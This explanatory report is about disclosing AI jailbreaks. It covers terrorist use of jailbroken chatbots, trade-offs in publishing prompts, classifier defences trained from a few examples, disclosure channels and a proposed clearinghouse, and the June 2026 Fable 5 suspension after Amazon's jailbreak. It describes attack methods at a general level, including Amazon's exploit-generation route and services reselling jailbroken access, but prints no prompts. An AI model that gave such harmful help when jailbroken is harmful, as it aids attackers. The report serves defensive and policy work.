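Armed groups have also learned to jailbreak models. Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram in Nigeria, who said both of its main factions had used commercial chatbots to help with explosives and attack planning. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, foreign jihadists visited one faction's camps between 2023 and 2025 and taught selected commanders to get past safeguards. According to ASIS International, Juelich also reports that similar training has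 probably reached other Islamic State affiliates, but this is an inference from how Islamic State usually shares skills.

The study doesn't measure how much AI improved the group's attacks or test whether the same methods work on the latest models. It also isn't clear where the trainers learned the methods. If they copied public posts, publication helped the group. But the commanders learned in person, so deleting the posts now would do little to stop the methods spreading.

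### The case for publishing

One argument for publishing is that public embarrassment pushes developers to fix problems. Anthropic had a new classifier in place within weeks of the public dispute over Fable 5, whereas Barton-Cooper's private email to xAI went unanswered. This comparison is weak evidence at best, since Anthropic was also under pressure from the US government. Shen and colleagues also reported their findings privately, to five organisations, and only one had acknowledged them by the time they submitted their paper.

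A researcher can usually embarrass a company without publishing the full prompt. Redacted results can show a journalist or customer that a model gave dangerous help, and they let buyers and lawmakers judge how strong its safeguards are. But a company can deny a claim that nobody can check. To confirm the claim, an independent expert could examine the prompt without making it public.

Secrecy also protects criminals who sell jailbreaks. According to research described in Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*, the chatbot service Kriminal advertises to cybercriminals and resells jailbroken access to Grok. Its customers don't need to see or write a jailbreak. If someone else found the jailbreak Kriminal relies on, telling SpaceXAI could put the service out of business.

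Some attackers don't need jailbreaks. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Sophos found a subscription service called Luciferus that can write malware and is sold as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. Keeping a jailbreak secret achieves little if it unlocks only what Luciferus already offers. Secrecy matters more for jailbreaks of the strongest commercial models, which can probably do things that such services can't.

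In *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) make the broadest case for releasing code. They argue that criminals will always find time to rebuild an attack from a description, while defenders are busy and need something they can run. They add that security researchers have largely rejected relying on secrecy because secrets are hard to keep and give people false confidence.

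The security company Rapid7 found that attackers exploited more than half of widely exploited vulnerabilities within a day of disclosure. This is an equally good reason to help defenders work faster and to withhold code until there is a fix. Attackers who can act within a day will usually benefit from the code before defenders do.

### Training defences from a few examples

Defenders benefit from seeing real jailbreaks. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether a developer could learn to block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. For each of six jailbreak strategies, they had an AI model write up to 1,000 imitations of each known example. They then trained a classifier on these imitations and harmless requests to screen what users type.

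Given one example of each jailbreak strategy, the best method cut the success rate of similar attacks more than 240-fold. It cut the success rate of variants the classifier had not seen more than 15-fold, with only a small increase in refusals of harmless requests.

This is a large improvement, but persistent attackers could still get through. Suppose a jailbreak originally worked 60% of the time. A 240-fold cut would reduce that to 0.25%, and a 15-fold cut would reduce it to 4%. If attempts are independent, someone who tries 50 times would have a 12% chance of succeeding at least once in the first case and an 87% chance in the second. The developer would therefore want examples of the variants too.

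The method also depends on someone noticing the jailbreak. Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can detect harmful answers after the model has given them. If nobody reports a jailbreak and the monitoring misses it, the developer has no example to learn from.

Defences need regular updates as well. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on one month of jailbreaks from 2023 and tested it on later ones. The share it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. Retraining the detector every week on its own judgements, with no new human labels, kept the share at about 0.3%. This method works when jailbreaks change gradually but fails on completely new kinds, so the researchers built a separate detector for those.

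The Chinese security firm Sangfor has since used a similar approach in a commercial product. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which trains a small classifier on at least 30 examples of a new threat. It adapts in 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process it replaced. Over two months it dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without human intervention, though some of these were new harmful topics rather than jailbreaks. Several of the researchers work for Sangfor, and the tests used the company's own product.

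None of this requires publishing prompts. Peng and colleagues' method would work just as well if a finder sent one example privately to the developer. An attacker could also use an AI model to produce imitations of a published prompt, so publication might help attackers and developers in much the same way.

Private sharing helps only the people who receive the examples. Sangfor's staff learn about new jailbreaks partly from academic preprints and security forums, and Piet and colleagues built their dataset from jailbreaks posted online. A small company or university team would lose these sources if finders sent prompts only to the largest developers. The argument for withholding prompts from the public is therefore much stronger if vetted researchers and smaller companies can still get them.

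### What researchers do in practice

Academic researchers often publish attacks without saying whether they notified the developer first. Lent and colleagues read 80 peer-reviewed papers on language model security published between 2019 and 2024. None stated that its authors had notified a developer. About half didn't discuss ethics, and 36% had no usable code because the authors released none, the link was broken, or the repository was empty.

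These figures don't show that 80 teams behaved badly. Many of the papers tested old models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, or models the researchers had trained themselves. Some described defences, and some authors may have notified a developer without mentioning it. Whether the missing 36% is a problem depends on the attack. Lent and colleagues count it as a failure to help defenders, but leaving out the code may be the responsible choice for an unfixed jailbreak. They accept this, and ask researchers who withhold code to explain why.

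A newer count, in Happe and Cito's *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025, since updated), covers 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 about AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. In nine of the papers (17%), the researchers bypassed a model's safeguards, and none of the nine reported telling the model's developer. Three other teams did contact developers about dangerous abilities they had seen.

The same 54 papers differed widely in what they released:

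| What the paper released | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | 21 | 39% |
| Attack prompts but not the full code | 6 | 11% |
| Nothing, or access only on request, for security reasons | 4 | 7% |
| Did not say | 23 | 43% |

Much of this code runs a hacking agent rather than a jailbreak, so the table doesn't directly measure how often researchers publish jailbreaks. It suggests few of them treat withholding as the default. Of the papers, 57% noted that criminals could misuse the work, but only 15% described a concrete step to reduce the danger.

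Researchers sometimes have a reason for not notifying anyone. *ADVERSA* explains that it used well-known kinds of jailbreak, so there was no new flaw to report. But if a well-known kind still works, the developer's defences against it are incomplete. Peng and colleagues' results suggest that even one new example could help to improve those defences, and researchers can simply email it to the developer.

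The influential paper *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou and colleagues, 2023) described an automated way to attack models from several companies. Before releasing the full method and code, the researchers told the companies that hosted the closed models. The researchers reasoned that the attack was simple, that similar ones had already appeared and that any determined team would eventually find it. They expected little extra harm for the time being because people were already sharing plenty of handmade jailbreaks, but they thought the risks would grow as models began to act on their own.

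Defenders used what Zou's team published. Peng and colleagues took their harmful test requests from the team's collection, and Piet and colleagues tested a detector on the team's attack. The case for publishing would be weaker today for a jailbreak of one of the best-defended models. FAR.AI searched with public techniques and found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so publishing one could give attackers something they couldn't easily find elsewhere.

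### What conferences require

Academic conferences can reject a paper whose authors disclosed a flaw irresponsibly. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (Cranor, Hazelwood and colleagues, 2024) compares the 2025 rules of two leading security conferences. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy considered 45 to 90 days' notice before publication enough in most cases. USENIX Security expected authors to report a flaw as soon as they discovered it, unless they had strong reasons to wait. Cranor and colleagues add that it is sometimes right to withhold certain results until someone has dealt with the problem.

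Security conferences still have different rules on disclosure. Happe and Cito compared six conferences' policies for 2026 and found that all six reserve the right to reject papers on ethical grounds. Four ask for coordinated disclosure in at least some circumstances, and the other two don't mention it. USENIX Security also asks authors to describe how they have reduced the risks, or list those that remain.

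Enforcing ethics requirements seems to get researchers' attention. Of the 1,154 papers that the four top security conferences published in 2024, 839 (73%) did not discuss ethics, according to *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025). USENIX Security made an ethics section compulsory in 2025. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026) report in *Reflection, Education, Consistency* that more than 20% of submissions were rejected in the first round, mainly because the section was missing. Some of the researchers they interviewed worried that people would have a language model write the section.

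These rules deal mostly with whether and when to tell the vendor, and leave authors to decide how much of an attack to publish. Conferences may also push authors to release more, since Cranor and colleagues suggest asking for code and data so that others can check the results. Many attack papers appear as preprints before conference reviewers see them, so a prompt may have been public for months by the time a reviewer objects to it.

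### A procedure applied to two invented cases

A finder could decide how much to publish in four steps:

1. Remove anything that would be dangerous even if the jailbreak stopped working, such as accurate instructions for a weapon.
2. Check whether the jailbreak and close variants still work on the original model, on other companies' models and on open-weight models.
3. For each level of detail, ask who needs it and whether they could get it privately. Publish it if the public benefit outweighs the help it would give attackers.
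4. Set a date to reconsider whatever remains secret.

In the first invented case, a tester gets the children's homework tutor to write finished history essays, but the jailbreak unlocks nothing else. After the company fixes it, the original prompt and 20 variants each fail in all 100 attempts. The original prompt also doesn't work on four competing tutors.

She can publish the full prompt along with her results. Other researchers can check her work, and a pupil who copies the prompt will get nothing from it. If she also wrote a program that rewords the prompt until it works, she should hold the program back at first, because it might find a new jailbreak. The company could run it privately and fix any jailbreaks it finds.

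In the second case, a researcher finds a universal jailbreak that gets two companies' hosted models and one open-weight model to help with cyberattacks. He reports it to all three developers and sets a 90-day deadline. By then, the first company has reduced the jailbreak's success rate from 80% to 30%, the second hasn't replied, and people are still running copies of the open-weight model.

On day 90, he should publish that the jailbreak exists, which models it affects and how many test tasks it completed, but not the models' answers. Customers can then take the risk into account, and the second company has a reason to respond. Naming the models gives attackers a target, but they would still have to find the jailbreak themselves.

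He should keep the general class of the jailbreak secret for now, because a skilled attacker might be able to reconstruct the jailbreak from it. He should share the prompts and code only with people who can use them to build defences. After six months he could reconsider. If both hosted models are fixed, he might reasonably describe the class, but he should probably withhold the full prompts until few people use the open-weight model or ordinary hacking tools offer the same help.

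His decision would change if he learned on day 20 that criminals were already using the jailbreak. Describing the class immediately could help companies that run the open-weight model search their logs for attacks. He should still withhold the prompts, since most criminals wouldn't have them yet.

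## Telling other developers and governments

A jailbreak often works on several companies' models, so a finder who reports it to one developer may leave the others exposed. The finder's NDA may forbid telling anyone else, and the first developer has little commercial reason to warn its rivals.

### Why one report is often not enough

Suppose the tester who got past the homework tutor's safeguards finds that the same prompt works on a rival company's tutor. The first company's NDA covers all her prompts and findings. She could argue that the rival tutor's response is a separate finding, but the prompt is the same, so by telling the rival she would be taking a legal risk to help a company that isn't paying her.

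The NDAs in OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology bounties don't clearly permit testers to report to a second developer, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe such reporting as legally ambiguous. The ambiguity is most harmful when a jailbreak affects many models. A developer can easily avoid the problem by letting researchers tell other affected companies, as Anthropic did in its Cyber Jailbreak programme.

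The first developer could also warn the others itself. In their survey of AI reporting systems, Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers do this, even when a competitor's model could plausibly have the same weakness. A developer that shares a jailbreak admits a failure to its rivals and saves them the work of finding it. But it also benefits if the warning prevents a disaster involving a rival's model, which could bring tighter rules for all developers.

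Finders could go to an outside coordinator instead, but they may not know of one. Many of the AI researchers who spoke to Longpre and colleagues did not know about even OpenAI's and Anthropic's own reporting routes, and even fewer knew about the organisations that coordinate fixes for software.

### Three existing channels

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit supported by the large AI companies. Its executive director told a congressional subcommittee that its six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). SpaceXAI is not a member, and neither is any Chinese developer.

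In March 2025, all the members of the Frontier Model Forum at the time signed an agreement to share information about risks specific to the most advanced AI. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories: exploitable flaws, including jailbreaks; threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model; and dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons. Sharing is voluntary and takes place between companies, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. An independent finder would therefore presumably have to report to a member and hope that it told the rest.

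The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have used the agreement to share security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Even a few shared jailbreaks could be valuable, since Peng and colleagues found that one example can help a developer block many similar attacks. But the *Progress Update* is the Forum's own account of its work, and outsiders can't tell whether members share most of the serious jailbreaks they learn about or only a few. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the agreement.

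CERT/CC, the software coordination centre, is open to far more people. Its form accepts anonymous reports about any company's system, although it has 13 compulsory fields. CERT/CC has begun to handle flaws in AI systems, but Longpre and colleagues say that people reporting AI flaws still use it too little. Its staff know how to contact many vendors at once and hold them to a deadline. They would probably need outside specialists to judge whether a model's answer about a pathogen was accurate.

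The newest channel is a US government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. President Trump told officials to create it in his executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities, confirm the ones it finds, and help distribute patches. Companies take part voluntarily.

The government announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July. A White House official told CNN that engineers from industry and government would work together to rank and fix flaws (Gold, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, 2026). The White House (2026) said the clearinghouse had already begun to take in vulnerabilities, but officials declined to name the participating companies. At the launch, they had not specified who would run it day to day or how it would protect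 sensitive data (SC Media, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026). By September, the law firm Wiley was describing it to companies as a new option for sharing flaws, with the Treasury among its managers (*AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, 2026).

Gold Eagle therefore seems to be running, though it's hard to tell how well. Experts interviewed in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown but that the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. Senator Mark Warner complained that a purely voluntary system would put banks and national security at risk. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied that the order balanced innovation and safety well (FedScoop, *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary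 cyber callout*, 2026).

Gold Eagle's scope is a bigger limitation for jailbreak finders. The order covers software vulnerabilities, including those that AI models discover, but doesn't mention jailbreaks of the models. A report of a hole that Fable 5 found in a bank's payment system would belong in Gold Eagle, but a report of a way past Fable 5's own safeguards probably wouldn't.

| | Frontier Model Forum agreement | CERT/CC | Gold Eagle |
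|---|---|---|---|
| **Flaws covered** | Jailbreaks and other flaws in advanced AI | Vulnerabilities in any system | Vulnerabilities in software |
| **Who can report** | Member companies | Anyone | Participating companies and organisations |
| **Who receives the report** | Other members | Affected vendors, and later the public | Government agencies and industry partners |
| **Known use** | Members have shared collections of jailbreaks | Long used for software, recently extended to AI | Receiving reports since July 2026, according to the government |

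An independent researcher with a jailbreak that works on several models could therefore report it directly only to CERT/CC, which has the least experience with jailbreaks.

### FLARE-AI and the single report

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a free, open-source reporting form, to connect existing channels rather than replace them. Before building it, they surveyed 12 reporting systems, of which 3 accept anonymous reports, 9 allow public disclosure and 8 coordinate with other organisations.

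The last figure may overstate how common coordination is. The eight include forms run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but a company can have a policy of coordinating with others and still rarely warn its rivals.

The forms also differ greatly in length. OpenAI's security form on Bugcrowd has 7 fields, while one from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, has 53. Recipients consider it important to know whether the finder has already published the flaw or is about to, but only CERT/CC's and Google's forms include that question.

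Between June and August 2025 the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including nine people who worked for AI developers. Finders wanted a short form, while those who would receive the reports wanted enough detail to reproduce the flaw. FLARE-AI therefore has up to 30 fields, of which only six are compulsory, and shows finders only the questions relevant to their case.

Suppose a researcher has a jailbreak that works on three developers' models. She would use FLARE-AI like this:

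1. She answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone malicious could use it, and whether it involves sexual images of children. A yes to the last one stops the submission and directs her to the proper authorities.
2. She describes the flaw once and names the models it affects.
3. FLARE-AI produces a report in a standard format that other organisations' computers can read, and suggests the three developers along with relevant coordinators and databases.
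4. She chooses the recipients, and FLARE-AI sends the report to them automatically, some through their computer systems and others by email. She can also download it and send it herself.

By default FLARE-AI keeps no copy, so an attacker who broke into it would not find a stockpile of unfixed flaws.

FLARE-AI saves finders from filling in several forms, but it doesn't ensure that they get a reply. A better-formatted report might have been no more effective than Barton-Cooper's email to xAI. FLARE-AI also can't release a finder from an NDA.

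Several organisations helped to design the system and promised to connect to it. Security researchers tried early versions using real flaws they had already found. These trials helped to remove confusing questions but didn't test whether developers would act on the reports. In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave still described FLARE-AI as an early-stage project that depended on developers choosing to engage. Longpre and colleagues have left it to later research to measure whether the system increases reporting or speeds up fixes.

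### The proposal for an independent clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an organisation that would check finders' identities, accept their jailbreaks all year and grade each one by a common standard. It would then tell every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time, under a limited embargo. Developers could also share material for training classifiers through the organisation. After the embargo, the finder could publish with credit and collect a bounty. The organisation would publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long its developer took to fix them.

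One advantage is that the organisation could set a single deadline for all developers. Suppose a jailbreak affects four developers, and each independently has an 80% chance of fixing it within 30 days. The chance that all four meet that deadline is only 41% (0.8⁴), so a finder who waits for the slowest developer will often wait longer than expected. An independent coordinator could decide how much to publish while some models are still exposed.

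The clearinghouse would have to store dangerous material. Longpre and colleagues warn that collecting flaws in one place creates a target for attackers, and a set of working universal jailbreaks for every major model would be very attractive. FLARE-AI avoids this risk by not storing reports, but an organisation that grades jailbreaks has to keep them at least until it has tested them. It could delete the models' answers once specialists had graded them, and the prompts once the developers had fixed the flaw. Hosting shared training data would undo some of this protection, since the data would contain jailbreaks too. The Forum might be a better host for that data, since its members already exchange such material.

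Under the proposal, participating developers would fund the bounties. If they also paid for the grading, the clearinghouse would depend on the companies whose failures it graded. Fixed contributions, agreed years in advance, would make it harder for a company to cut funding over an unwelcome grade. Companies that paid nothing would still benefit from any warnings they received, but withholding warnings from them would endanger the public. The clearinghouse should probably warn all companies about the most serious jailbreaks and reserve other services, such as help with fixes, for those that pay.

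Developers already worry that a record of a flaw could help someone sue them. A clearinghouse would create a record they couldn't control, including the date it told them about the flaw. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) argues in an issue brief that clearer legal protections would encourage companies to share information. Lawmakers could, for example, prevent plaintiffs from using a report as evidence, but only if the developer fixed the flaw by the deadline. The clearinghouse's staff would also need protection, because they would sometimes handle material that is illegal to possess.

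All of this requires the developers' consent. Without it, they could ban the clearinghouse's accounts, refuse to confirm a jailbreak or not fix it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that each company promise to join a shared severity framework if its competitors do the same, so that none has to go first. The same promise could work for a clearinghouse. Companies that ignore reports now would be the least likely to join, although publishing repair times might embarrass some of them into it.

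### What developers have to tell governments

Under the US order of 2 June, officials are to design a voluntary arrangement in which a developer gives the government access to its most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order does not require developers to report jailbreaks. By its own terms, the section on this arrangement does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

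The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report some incidents involving high-risk AI systems. But a jailbreak that a tester reports privately, before it causes harm, probably wouldn't count.

Governments may still hear about jailbreaks informally. According to the Forum's brief, developers sometimes voluntarily tell officials about new threats or early results from their own testing. The two sides can then talk before all the details are settled, but the developer can't be sure how officials will use the information. Ten days after the US order, the government restricted two models after another company told it about a jailbreak.

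### The Claude Fable 5 case, June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. The US government and the UK's AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way past those safeguards. Their report remains unpublished, but Anthropic says the method got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

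Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy also said that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models. This account comes from two people familiar with Amazon, so it may present the company's role favourably.

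On Friday the government told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and gave it 90 minutes. An "is-informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that such a letter tells a particular company that it needs an export licence. Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even someone living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationalities, so by 10 p.m. it had suspended both models for everyone.

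Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. The company had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the decision.

Anthropic had also shown the report to Katie Moussouris, the bug bounty expert. She described it within days in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The Amazon researchers had used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They got Fable 5 to repair the code, then did several steps by hand to produce scripts that tested the repairs. An attacker could misuse this process, since a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, but Moussouris considered it ordinary and essential defensive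 work.

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. The talks had ended without agreement by Tuesday 16 June, but two days later Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal. Anthropic then tested whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything new. It found that three other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

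Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier to block the technique. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 was available again the next day, and in July Anthropic opened its Cyber Jailbreak programme to outside reports.

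Anthropic also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks, let officials test its new safeguards and take part in the federal clearinghouse. These promises fill part of the gap in the order, but they cover only one company, and the government has not promised to tell Anthropic what it learns elsewhere.

Pliny the Liberator's jailbreak claim from the same week is separate from Amazon's finding, which Amazon reported privately while Pliny posted his claim on X. Anthropic maintained on 30 June that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported so far was minor, which would include Pliny's. Even if Anthropic was wrong about his, that wouldn't show that Amazon's was serious. Anthropic believed the government had received only one jailbreak, and the technique Anthropic describes is Amazon's.

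### How the government, Anthropic and the critics explain it

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that when a member of Congress asked whether Kessler's own bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the letter and said no such review was necessary.

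The government's case is hard to judge because, as Just Security noted, it had not published the order, its reasons or its legal basis. If CAISI assessed the jailbreak before the letter went out, the department doesn't seem to have released the result. Kessler's bureau also has an interest in defending its powers, and at that hearing it was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

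Officials also had reasons to distrust Anthropic that were unrelated to Amazon's report. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose", and the government had responded by labelling it a supply-chain risk. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency wanted emergency export controls even before Fable 5's release. One worry was that Anthropic had given Mythos to a South Korean company that officials suspected of links to China. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* Mythos (Nolan, 2026) also lists fear of Chinese access among the reported motives. The jailbreak may therefore have triggered a decision that some officials already wanted.

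Anthropic says the government recalled a model used by hundreds of millions of people over a narrow jailbreak that gave attackers nothing new. It also says the same standard would stop almost every new model from any company. Anthropic had a lot to lose, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public and investors had recently valued it at $965 billion. Its tests of other models are still useful evidence because it named models that anyone could try, but outsiders can't repeat the tests exactly without Amazon's report.

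Amazon had conflicting interests. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose if the company suffered, but it also develops the competing Nova models. An Amazon spokesperson said that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it doesn't reveal those discussions. Amazon told the developer first, as is usual in coordinated disclosure. The trouble began when a government heard about the flaw before anyone had agreed how serious it was.

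About 100 security professionals sided with Anthropic and signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, arguing that other models could do similar work and that defenders needed the best tools. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, names Nvidia, Google and Zoom among the signatories' employers. The signatories were well placed to judge what other models could do, but their agreement is weaker evidence about what Amazon had found, because Moussouris says she was the only outside expert who had read the report.

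Moussouris has a commercial interest in the subject because her company, Luta Security, advises organisations on handling vulnerabilities. She also sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which she was criticising. She told *The Atlantic* that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). An unnamed source told Axios that the White House regarded her as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's decision to consult her may have made matters worse. Both sides would have avoided that dispute if they had agreed on a reviewer in advance, whatever the merits of her analysis.

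She had predicted that the behaviour couldn't meaningfully be fixed without weakening the model for defenders. The new classifier did block almost all uses of the technique, with an acknowledged increase in false alarms. She argues in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that attackers can switch to other models while defenders put up with the refusals. It is unclear how much real defensive work the classifier has interrupted, and whether it has stopped any attacks that another model wouldn't have helped with.

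Lawyers objected to the method rather than the technical judgement. Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress hadn't written the export laws for models that people use over the internet. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that the letter restricted the models rather than particular outputs, and questions whether access to a model counts as an export. Members of both parties in Congress also questioned the bureau's approach at the July hearing. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, criticised making policy through private letters to individual companies.

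Kessler saw the episode as a useful precedent. He said companies now knew that the government had tools to limit the spread of their models if they didn't follow the route in the June order. That makes the order's voluntary arrangement less voluntary in practice. The prospect of such limits could encourage developers to tell officials about jailbreaks early, but it could also discourage them from looking for jailbreaks or asking a company like Amazon to look.

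### What might have changed the outcome

Publishing Amazon's results would have let outsiders check the main factual dispute. The report tested Fable 5 on code with known or planted flaws, so a summary listing the flaws it found would have given attackers little help. Other researchers could then have tested older models on the same code and learned, perhaps within a day or two, whether Fable 5 had found anything those models could not. The 90-minute deadline was too short for this, so publication would more likely have shortened the suspension than prevented it.

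A shared severity scale would have directed everyone to the same comparison. On the scale that Anthropic later proposed, a jailbreak with no capability gain gets the lowest rating, and Anthropic's tests of other models suggest that Amazon's jailbreak would have received it. Anthropic drafted the scale after the dispute, so it's not surprising that it supports the company's side. But Amazon helped develop it, and officials who thought the rating too low would have had to say which of the four scores was wrong.

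A scale can't determine what a government should do about a rating, though. Officials who feared that China might obtain the underlying model could have accepted a rating of zero and still wanted the controls. But they would at least have had to defend the controls on those grounds instead of citing the jailbreak.

An independent grader could have helped most when Jassy spoke to Bessent. If Amazon had sent its report to a clearinghouse like the one Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose, Anthropic and the government would have received it at the same time, with a grade from someone who owned no shares in Anthropic and had no quarrel with it. CAISI has the technical skill for this role, but it belongs to the department that issued the letter. AISI is further removed from the dispute, though US officials might not want to rely on a foreign government's opinion.

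The case also complicates the argument for letting testers tell governments about jailbreaks. A tester in Anthropic's biology bounty would have needed the company's consent to do what Jassy did. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would remove that restriction, which makes sense if a developer is ignoring a serious flaw. But a government may overreact to a jailbreak that hasn't been reliably graded, and developers would then have a stronger reason to keep their NDAs broad. Governments could reduce this risk by promising to give the developer the evidence in writing and to wait a few days for an independent assessment before acting, unless an attack is already under way.
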